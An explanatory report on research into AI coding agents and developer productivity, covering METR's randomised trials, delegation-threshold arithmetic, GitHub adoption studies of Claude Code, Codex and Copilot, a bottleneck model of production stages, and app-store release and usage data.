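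Human time starts to fall much faster at each switch, though it does not drop suddenly. Just above a quality of 0.92, a small improvement in the AI saves nearly 30 times as much time as the same improvement just below it. Raising quality from 0.90 to 0.95 saves 3 minutes, almost as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.90. Over a few months of steady progress, this acceleration could easily look like a jump in output.

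The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, two easy steps and two hard ones take 28 minutes by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the AI isn't worth using at all. If the two easy steps come one after the other, the AI can do both before a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. This might be one reason agents took over side projects sooner than large applications, where a developer often has to stop and consult colleagues.

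The theory assumes that failures are independent, that the person always recognises a bad result, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. The last assumption is doubtful for code, where more steps usually mean more lines to read. Demirer and colleagues reply that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less effort than doing the added step separately.

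Their evidence is stronger for chaining than for sudden reorganisation. They compared a US government catalogue of occupational tasks with records of what people used Claude for. After allowing for differences between kinds of work, they found that a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if its immediate neighbour did. But AI-assisted tasks came in runs averaging only 1.45, and a language model had supplied the order of the tasks. A separate catalogue of business processes supported the prediction that scattered steps hold back AI use, but the occupational data did not clearly support it. They did not follow any workplace as the models improved, so their tests can't show whether work reorganises abruptly at a threshold.

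Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) predicted abrupt reorganisations in a draft of *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* dated 21 November 2025, three days before Opus 4.5 came out. So they didn't devise the idea to explain what programmers reported in January, although they gave no date or size for the change.

### Mistakes that get through

Suppose the developer now misses one in ten failures instead of catching them all, and each missed failure takes ten hours to fix later. Her threshold on the 60-minute task then rises from 50% to 74%. At p = 0.55, where she seemed to be saving three minutes, delegating now takes 21 minutes longer per task than working by hand. She might not notice, because someone else may do the later fixes. Code written by hand also has faults, so only the additional ones should count against the agent.

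Lijo suggests reporting how much time a missed fault would have to waste to cancel out the time a tool saves. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra faults in every hundred tasks, each extra fault would have to waste ten hours. He also argues that people who trust a tool too much will look faster while producing worse work, because they skip the checking.

His experiment on this used an AI reviewer, so it provides little direct evidence about people. The reviewer could look up each of nine figures in short financial briefs, and its instructions assigned a loss in minutes to every look-up and every missed error. When it knew that 30% of the briefs contained an error, it caught them all. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the assigned values, the reviewer saved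 21 minutes per brief on look-ups and lost 135 to missed errors.

In a related test, the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between them close to the error rate at which a full check became worthwhile. The threshold argument predicts this abrupt switch, but the reviewer was given all the costs and simply did the arithmetic.

A developer has no such figures. After 20 tasks, her estimate of a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, too large to distinguish an agent at 45% from one at 55%. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, she would need to check about 300 tasks in a row without finding a failure. People who stopped checking within a few weeks were probably acting more on trust than on evidence.

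### Why so many tasks at once?

The bigger problem is that the argument overstates the size of the switch, because a developer's tasks don't all have the same threshold. If hers range evenly from 20% to 80%, raising p from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the share she delegates from 42% to 58%.

The measured gains in late 2025 were hardly larger than that. On METR's curve, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 raised success on a one-hour task by about 6 percentage points, which would move a tenth of her tasks. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raised it by roughly 15 points, which would move a quarter. Karpathy reported a change of 60 percentage points, which better reliability alone doesn't explain unless his tasks happened to have very similar thresholds.

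Changes in c could account for some of the difference, because better tests or less supervision lower the threshold for many tasks together. So could chaining, where delegating one step makes it worthwhile to delegate neighbouring steps. Developers also need time to learn to work with agents. If learning takes ten hours, a developer who saves three minutes per task needs 200 tasks to recover that time, while one who saves 24 minutes needs 25. Busy developers will sensibly put off learning until agents are well past the threshold, and then delegate a lot of work at once. Their output does jump, because a developer who first delegates when p is 0.9 goes straight from 60 minutes per task to 36.

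This makes the holidays and social media more plausible as triggers. A quiet fortnight gives developers more time to learn to use an agent. A developer close to her threshold has little to gain or lose by switching, so other people's enthusiasm may be enough to persuade her.

*My personal tipping point* (2026), a programmer's blog post, has elements of both explanations. Its author first wrote most of a week's code with agents on 12–16 January, after the holidays, and mentions that the buzz on social media had been building for a while. But the task, adding an interactive menu to a data tool with an unfamiliar library, was also ideal for delegation. The post calls it "easy to describe and easy to verify", and the author would not have thought it worth doing by hand. For a task like that, the developer should compare the time it takes to try the agent with the value of the result, rather than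 with the time the work would take by hand. If the result is worth V minutes to her, she should try the agent when p exceeds c/V, and each success adds software that would not otherwise exist.

The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people may have gone back from hobby projects to more tightly defined work, or that new users changed the mix. But overall use kept growing. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and a later Anthropic study, with session data up to April 2026, reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This growth suggests that people weren't just experimenting over the holidays. Fashion may still have led them to try the tools, which they then kept using because they worked. If developers had to go back to the models of August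 2025, they would write much more of their code by hand again if reliability was what mattered, but most would keep delegating to the older models if the main obstacle had been learning to delegate.

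## Trials of how much faster developers work

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much time a coding tool saves. Researchers randomly decide which developers may use the tool, or on which tasks, and compare the results. This requires developers who are willing to work without the tool. They were easy to find for trials of autocomplete, but much harder to find once agents had spread.

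### The Copilot trials

The most familiar figures come from studies of GitHub Copilot when it was an autocomplete tool. Peng and colleagues (2023) recruited freelance programmers through Upwork and had them all write the same simple web server in JavaScript. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that those with Copilot finished 56% faster, with an interval of 21% to 89%. Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the combined result as 26% more completed tasks, with the largest gains among less experienced developers.

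We can't learn much about agents from either result, because these trials measured the effect of help with writing code, not of delegating work to agents. The outcome measures were also rather loose. A basic web server is the kind of exercise that appears many times in models' training data. At the companies, the "tasks" were pull requests, and a developer can submit more of them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

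### METR's first experiment

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) raised both objections and designed METR's first experiment to avoid them. Sixteen open-source developers listed real bugs and feature requests from projects they already worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. Because the developers had defined each task beforehand, longer code or extra pull requests couldn't make AI look better.

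These developers knew their projects very well, having contributed for five years and made 1,500 commits on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, put their work through the project's normal review, and reported how long they had spent, including time on changes reviewers requested.

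Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which differed from METR's measurement by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they had a fair idea which tasks would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

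The slowdown is odd because the developers were free to ignore the AI. A developer who knew her delegation threshold would have used AI only where it saved time. Either the developers misjudged where it would, or some of them accepted slower work because it was easier. METR considered 20 possible causes and thinks five are likely, including over-optimism about AI. It is less sure that developers accepted slower work for the sake of ease, but some did say that working with AI took less effort.

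The other four likely causes fit the threshold formula. The developers' familiarity with the code made H, the time by hand, unusually short. The models weren't very reliable, and the projects' size and unwritten knowledge lowered p further. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, which added to c. Waiting for the model took only 4% of their time.

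Inexperience with the tools seems a weaker explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and METR found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But the experiment had only 16 developers, too few to separate the causes properly. METR also said its result was consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

A participant wrote on LessWrong (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*) that they had withheld from the study tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more. They also warned that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

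### The second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February, with data from more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
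| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group clearly saved time. The evidence that something changed between the two experiments is stronger. If the estimates of +19% and −18% are independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. This calculation is rough, and the ten developers who came back may not have been typical of the sixteen.

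The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that AI saves time on new code and that the gains shrink or reverse on mature code, which is a popular way of reconciling the trials. If so, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated gain is smaller. The intervals overlap too much for this result to refute the conjecture, but the result doesn't support it either.

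*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much the effect varied. Over the whole sample, AI reduced the time taken by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest, a difference in the direction they had predicted. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD gives no margins of error, and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference between the two groups of tasks.

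These figures also cannot show whether anything changed in November, because the experiment started more than three months before Opus 4.5 came out and METR's estimates pool the whole period.

### Which way the errors run

METR considers the second experiment unreliable, mainly because of the developers and tasks missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, though the share of tasks held back could be much smaller. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

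Both omissions make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the time a developer spends on five of her ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the other five. AI then saves her 25% of her time. If she keeps three of the five tasks it helps with out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Suppose a developer values her time at $200 an hour and can do a one-hour task in half an hour with AI. If she does one such task with AI and one without, the one without takes an extra half-hour, which is worth $100 to her. She would earn $225 for the two tasks at the old rate and $75 at the new one, so she would take part at the old rate but not the new one, even with the same tools. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR (2026) thinks higher expectations of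 AI mattered more than the pay cut. But both changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones left in the comparison were too easy, which again makes AI look worse than it should.

The other problems don't all bias the results in this direction. Developers who use several agents often do something else while they wait, so they struggle to say how long each task took. Counting all 40 minutes that an agent was running makes AI look too slow, while leaving out the time the developer spent getting back into the task makes it look too fast. Differences in quality can also distort the comparison, because extra tests and documentation in the AI version would hide a saving, while sloppier code would exaggerate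 one. Developers also said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted, and the time saved on a task that nobody would have done by hand can exaggerate what the developer gained.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. To correct for this, TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest measured gains, which raised the estimated time saving from 6% to 20%. This correction is deliberately generous but could still be too low, because developers who avoid issues that take ten times as long by hand may be unlike anyone in the data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) refers to "material acceleration" from recent models, but the February post calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change, which seems the better description.

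### Developers who won't work by hand

The refusals are some evidence that AI saves those developers a lot of time, because METR was offering to pay them for work on their own projects. The developer in the pay example would take the $50 rate if AI saved her less than 40% of the time on each task.

But developers refuse to take part because of how much time they believe AI saves them, and that belief can be wrong. In METR's first experiment, developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. If they had refused to take part because of that belief, METR would have seen refusals even though AI saved no time. Developers may also dislike going back to working without AI. One in the second experiment compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which is more comfortable as well as faster. The refusals are therefore weak evidence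 of large gains.

Developers' refusals to work without AI are much stronger evidence that they changed how they work than that they became faster. Measuring a speed gain requires knowing how long the work would have taken otherwise, while the refusals directly show what developers chose to do. In early 2025 METR could find 16 developers who would do about half their tasks without AI. Within a year a growing share of similar developers would not. The lower pay makes this change harder to quantify, but it can't be the whole explanation, because lower pay would only put off people who already minded working without AI. METR describes agents spreading among open-source developers throughout 2025, so the refusals don't show that the switch took only a few weeks.

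### Estimates without a control group

If developers won't work by hand, researchers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, Amy Deng of METR (2026) did this for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, all produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

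The resulting savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. Deng calls these soft upper bounds, partly because GPT-5 usually estimated longer times than people did in the 34 cases Deng could compare. The transcripts also leave out everything staff did without Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster for the other half is 2.5 times as fast overall. Some of the work would also never have happened without AI. Such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests from one person.

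The way time is counted probably inflates the figures too, since half an hour spent reading code without typing may add almost nothing to the total. All the staff members Deng asked for their own estimates gave lower figures than those based on the transcripts. This reverses the pattern of the first experiment, but METR's staff know better than most people how misleading it can be to feel faster.

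The person with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Deng points out that METR may have missed this kind of gain in its experiments because it assigned tasks one at a time. The gain may also be less valuable than it looks if the extra agents do less important work.

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, about a quarter of them software engineers, about AI's effect on their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although METR's first experiment was finding a slowdown at about that time. Both results could be right, since the groups were different.

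Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the most extreme answers look doubtful. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Trials with 2026 tools

METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and experiments that assign AI use by developer instead of by task. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would deter even more of those who dislike working without AI. Another option is to give everyone fixed tasks. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a version of this at an industrial company, where robot programmers set aside two full days and did each type of task once with an agent and once without. They couldn't hold back awkward tasks, but the team lead set time limits,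 which can cut off the longest ones.

A trial published in 2026 may also use a much older model. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students either an agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, both based on GPT-4.1. The students with the agent built a small web game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code less well and did little better than the others when they had to extend it without the agent. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 developers, AI also lowered comprehension. PPC Land reports that quiz scores averaged 50% with AI and 67% without, and that the AI users were only marginally faster. The time saved on one task may therefore overstate the gain if the developer has to return to the code later.

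The largest trial with 2026 tools studied social scientists, who write code to analyse data. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and, in March, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. This avoids METR's main problem because nobody had to give anything up. However, the comparison is weaker because researchers in the control group could use any tools they liked. 34% of the researchers with free access used AI for data cleaning, but so did 25% of the others. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering an agent to people who were slow to take one up, and probably understates the effect of using one. After six months, the researchers with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They had not submitted or posted more papers, though six months is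 a short time to finish one.

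## From code written to software released and used

The social scientists in Anthropic's trial started more projects with Claude Code but had not posted more papers after six months. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, whom they tracked before and after the developers took up AI tools. They estimate that developers who adopted supervised agents changed 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but their projects had only 20% more releases.

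The economists used GitHub's public records of what developers do, so they didn't need volunteers willing to work without AI. But they also didn't randomly assign who used AI, so the result depends on how well they chose the developers to compare.

### Finding a fair comparison

Each tool leaves its own traces. Codex opens pull requests from branches whose names start with "codex/", and GitHub's unattended agent opens them from a bot account. Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so Demirer and colleagues dated a developer's adoption of the tool to the day she first committed such a file. For Copilot's autocomplete and its supervised agent, they used confidential Microsoft records. The autocomplete users all subscribed in 2022, when autocomplete was all Copilot offered, and the agent users all started in 2025.

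The researchers matched each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who had never adopted any of the tools and had made a similar number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks. For instance, they might compare a developer who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025 with one who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024, and follow both for 30 weeks. Comparing adopters with other developers in 2025 would be less reliable, because many of those developers used AI without leaving a public trace, and those who avoided it may have been less active for other reasons. Using the same weeks of the year also accounts for holidays. However, anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of the tool.

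Developers may also adopt a tool just when they are about to do a lot of work. To see how much this matters, the economists ran the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Commits rose sharply after people adopted either product and then fell back. By weeks 21 to 30, the GitHub Pro effect was indistinguishable from zero and the Docker effect was 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Even if Docker's whole 23% came from timing, agents would still account for a gain of about 86%.

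The adoption dates could also make the gains look too small. Demirer and colleagues had no usage records for Cursor, so some of their "new" agent users had probably been using one for months. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), another GitHub study of Claude Code, leaves out developers who had already used a different agent, because their first Claude commit doesn't show when they began delegating.

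### Gains at each stage

The table gives the estimated gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For unattended agents, the gain includes only the agent's own work, as a percentage of the developer's previous output.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
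| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 12% |

The study's best-known figures come from adding up the three AI columns. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when supervised agents are added, and 180% when unattended agents are added too. The same sum gives increases of about 50% for projects and 30% for releases, although the figure for releases leaves out unattended agents because they can't publish releases. These totals combine separate estimates for different people in different years, so the 180% is not a measured change in the commits of developers who went from no AI to all three tools.

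The percentages are also averages over people, which gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Before adopting an agent, the busiest quarter of developers in the study made about three-quarters of all commits. In a separate calculation, the busiest tenth made only 12% more commits, and the tenth with the most releases gained nothing. Total output therefore rose by much less than the headline percentages.

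Long-winded code inflates the number of lines but not the number of pull requests or releases. Demirer and colleagues also considered whether developers had started splitting their work into more commits, and they argue against this because the average commit didn't get shorter. That is weak evidence when the code itself is so much longer, since a developer could split her work into smaller pieces and still have more lines in each. However, splitting would exaggerate the gain in commits and so make the drop between the gain in lines and the gain in commits look too small, so it doesn't explain why the gains shrink.

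The 20% increase in releases is the most important figure in the table and one of the weakest. For each week, the economists count how many of the projects a developer worked on in the past 12 weeks published a release. Someone else may have made the release, and five releases of one project in a week count as one. A developer who uses an agent to send small fixes to more projects will therefore see her count rise even if none of those projects publishes releases more often. Developers worked on 26% more projects, which alone could explain the 20% increase.

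The estimate also covers only developers with at least one release before adoption, who account for about 12% of the agent adoptions in the sample. It therefore misses people who released software for the first time because an agent made it possible. The result also varies a lot by tool. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code adopters and 38% among people who took up GitHub's unattended agent, but hardly at all among Codex adopters, who opened 62% more pull requests of their own. The economists can't tell whether the tools or the people using them explain the difference.

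Subtracting Docker's 12% from the agents' 20% leaves 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. So if all of Docker's effect is bias, we can't rule out that agents had no effect on releases. Subtracting all of it is probably too strict, because Docker makes software easier to ship and people may adopt it when preparing for a release. But the evidence for a gain in commits is much stronger than the evidence for a gain in releases.

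The figures for agents also mix work from before and after Opus 4.5. People who adopted an agent by mid-April 2025 had finished all ten weeks before the model's release, while those who adopted one after June reached week 21 only after it. The analysis stops in early February 2026, so these figures exclude people who adopted after early September. The table therefore can't show how much the new models changed the gains.

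### The rise after Opus 4.5

The result most relevant to late 2025 concerns people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, in February or March 2025. Because the group is fixed, later adopters can't affect its results. The group's commits rose at first, fell back, and then held steady above the controls' while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. The gap widened sharply after Opus 4.5 came out.

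This is the closest thing so far to measured evidence of the change Karpathy described. The same developers used the same product before and after the new model arrived, and they already had at least eight months' experience with the product. METR's series showed no clear break in model ability at that point, but a modest improvement could still have made the model good enough for these developers to delegate a lot more work to it.

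Demirer and colleagues think the rise came from better models rather than from developers getting better at using them. They point to the first autocomplete users in 2022, whose gains didn't grow over the following months while the model behind the tool stayed the same. That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because managing an agent takes much more learning than accepting suggestions. Still, gradual learning alone is unlikely to produce a sharp rise within weeks of a release.

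Anthropic also kept updating Claude Code, so the harness could have been responsible. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested this by running a later model, Claude Opus 5, on 45 hard tasks in a version of Claude Code from 1 September 2025 and in one from a year later. The number of tasks it passed differed by at most one between the two versions, although the cost changed. This suggests that a year of harness updates added little to what the model could do. But Opus 4.5 may have depended more on its harness than Opus 5 does. The test also doesn't show whether the updates made people more comfortable letting the agent work unattended.

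Price is another possible explanation. Anthropic announced Opus 4.5 at a third of Opus 4.1's price for developers, so some people may have used the best model more often because they could afford to. The holidays are also hard to rule out. Comparing with the same weeks a year earlier accounts for the usual Christmas lull, but not for the possibility that unusually many people spent their time off trying a new model. The published chart ends at about the turn of the year, so it covers only a few weeks after the release.

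The early adopters were enthusiasts, and the chart shows only their commits. The chart is good evidence that the amount of code they produced changed suddenly, but it doesn't show a jump in finished software.

Data from the code editor Cursor cover more ordinary users and show a slower response. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago and Cursor's Luke Melas-Kyriazi studied developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* reports that weekly messages to the AI rose 44% per user. Demirer and colleagues cite this as a response to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the increase is measured over the whole period, including more than four months before either model came out.

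Developers first used the better models for more work of the same kind and turned to harder work four to six weeks later. Over the full period, messages about simple tasks rose 22% and those about complex tasks rose 68%, with most of the growth in complex ones coming in the last six weeks. Opus 4.6 was out by then, so the late-2025 models may not have caused all of that growth. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that developers needed time to discover what the models could do and that firms needed time to change their workflows.

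The number of messages is also an awkward measure of progress, because a user might send more when the agent becomes more useful or when it needs more correcting, and a very reliable agent could need fewer for the same job. The breakdown by type of work is more informative. Messages about documentation rose 62%, architecture 52% and code review 51%, while those about the look of the user interface rose only 15%. This could mean people were spending more time managing the code agents had written, although they may also have started trusting agents with a wider range of work.

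Across GitHub as a whole, growth sped up earlier. The numbers of merged pull requests and new public projects grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then rose above that trend from early 2025, when supervised agents arrived. Merged pull requests accelerated more than new projects, consistent with the results for individual developers. By early 2026, more than 5% of all public commits carried Claude Code's signature. This probably understates its share, because developers often commit an agent's work under their own names.

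### A model of successive stages

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and further effort. A pull request, for example, needs commits and somebody to combine them into a change worth reviewing. If the number of commits doubles but the effort available to combine them stays the same, the number of pull requests will less than double.

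If output at one stage grows by a factor of A, the model gives the growth at the next stage as

gain at the next stage = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how much a stage depends on what it receives from the stage before. At θ = 0.75, 1% more input from the previous stage initially gives 0.75% more output. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above one, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewing time. If it is close to zero, the two are more like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without wheels to go with them.

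The economists fitted the model to the results for autocomplete, which affects only the writing of code. The best match was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete users changed 228% more lines, so A starts at 3.28. The gain in files is then

[0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.54

Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives a gain of 1.30 for commits, and repeating this three more times gives the gain for releases. The table also shows the gains if code takes no effort to produce and A is infinite.

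| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Free code, model | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | 3.28 | Unlimited | 8.41 |
| Files | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 2.87 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 2.09 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

Even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the effort available at the later stages hasn't changed. According to the model, autocomplete had already achieved nearly all of that gain by 2022, so an agent that wrote code a hundred times faster but did nothing else would add little.

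Supervised agents did better than this limit at every stage after the first, probably because they also help with files, commits and pull requests. Help at a later stage raises releases more because the gain has fewer stages left to pass through. In the model, doubling the number of pull requests raises releases by 25%, far more than unlimited code would.

The formula fits the measured results for supervised agents fairly well. From their 65% gain in pull requests, it predicts 21% more releases, close to the measured 20%, but it overestimates the gain in projects (34% predicted, 26% measured). For unattended agents, the gain in pull requests is about twice the gain in commits, probably because these agents open pull requests themselves. However, the study counts pull requests when they are opened, so its figures include any that reviewers later reject.

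Agents seem to be taking on more of the later work. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code sessions over seven months, the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half, and people increasingly used Claude Code to deploy and run software. If that continues, the limit in the model will rise. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from MIT's business school, Demirer says some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people still have to do because AI is bad at them. Others, such as slow approvals, come from workflows that organisations designed before they had AI.

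The 9% limit also depends on developers not putting the time they save into the later stages. Suppose a developer spends a third of her time writing code and the rest on other work. If writing code no longer takes any time and she spreads the saved time evenly over her other work, each later stage gets 50% more effort. The model's equations then give 64% more releases instead of 9%. In a team, this works only if the people who used to write code can test, review and release it.

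Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that holding effort fixed is a big simplification. The autocomplete users could reallocate their time, and their releases still rose by only about 10%. But autocomplete probably saved them much less time than not having to write code at all would, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen in that case.

The fit deserves some caution because it uses two parameters to match five gains, with the same values for every stage, and the economists give no margin of error for either. Docker's gains also fall from 183% for lines to 12% for releases, very much like autocomplete's, though Docker doesn't write code. Part of the pattern may therefore come from how the stages are measured. Line counts are erratic, since importing one large file can add far more lines than a normal week's work, and the economists divide each developer's output by her own earlier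 average, which may be tiny.

Some loss between code and releases is very likely, and economists make the same weak-link argument about whole economies. But the value of 0.25 is better seen as an illustration of strong bottlenecks than as a measurement. The economists call their production function highly stylised and do not claim to have identified the real one.

### More apps, but not more use

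A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. They used repeated snapshots of each, because counting only the apps still there would miss those that had disappeared.

Apple's App Store changed the most. It gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month between 2023 and early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, but growth had already picked up in 2024, before agents were common. New apps on Google Play fell for a long time, to around 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

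Estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower help to date the rise in new apps on Apple's store. The number released each year fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to Tilley's article in The Information, *The Vibe Coding Effect?*. Releases in December 2025 were 60% higher than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, and Tilley reports an 84% increase for the first quarter of 2026. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) gives a total of about 560,000 for the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025, so releases must have more than doubled in the second quarter. Growth seems to have kept speeding up for a year, rather than jumping once in December.

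Agents may not be the only cause of the rise in new apps. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counts 557,000 new apps in 2025, up from 448,000 in 2024, and attributes the increase to TikTok as well as AI coding. Several unknown apps had become hits after people promoted them in short videos, which gave others a reason to publish their own. But TikTok promotion doesn't explain why GitHub activity also rose sharply at about the same time.

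Total use of new apps did not rise. For each month's new apps, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads received in the first three months. They used ratings for Apple's store because Apple doesn't publish download figures. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly flat on Apple's and Google's stores and fell on Chrome's, where they had already been falling. Sensor Tower's figures for the whole App Store are similar. In the first half of 2026, downloads rose by just 2% while the number of new apps doubled, according to Mendes (2026), *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*.

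Most of the additional apps seem to have found almost no audience. The share of new iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025, so the share with at least ten fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps grew by 60% over the same period, as Sensor Tower's December figure suggests, the number reaching ten ratings rose by only about 7%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

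One explanation is that the additional apps are worse. An agent can build an app that Apple will accept, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and work out what people want. When coding takes less effort, people also build apps from ideas that were never worth much effort. The average app could then get worse even if every developer who would have published without agents made a better one.

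The other explanation is that users have trouble finding good new apps. People have limited time for apps, and only some apps can appear near the top of search results and recommendations. Three months is also a short time to build an audience. When the study's data ended, the oldest apps from the agent era had been out for little more than a year.

Demirer and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The hits on TikTok suggest that an unknown app can still find a large audience quickly, which is slight evidence for the low-quality explanation. But those hits were marketed successfully, so they are weak evidence about good apps that weren't. Following the same apps for longer would help. If slow discovery is the main problem, apps from early 2025 should keep gaining users in their second year, faster than older apps did at the same age.

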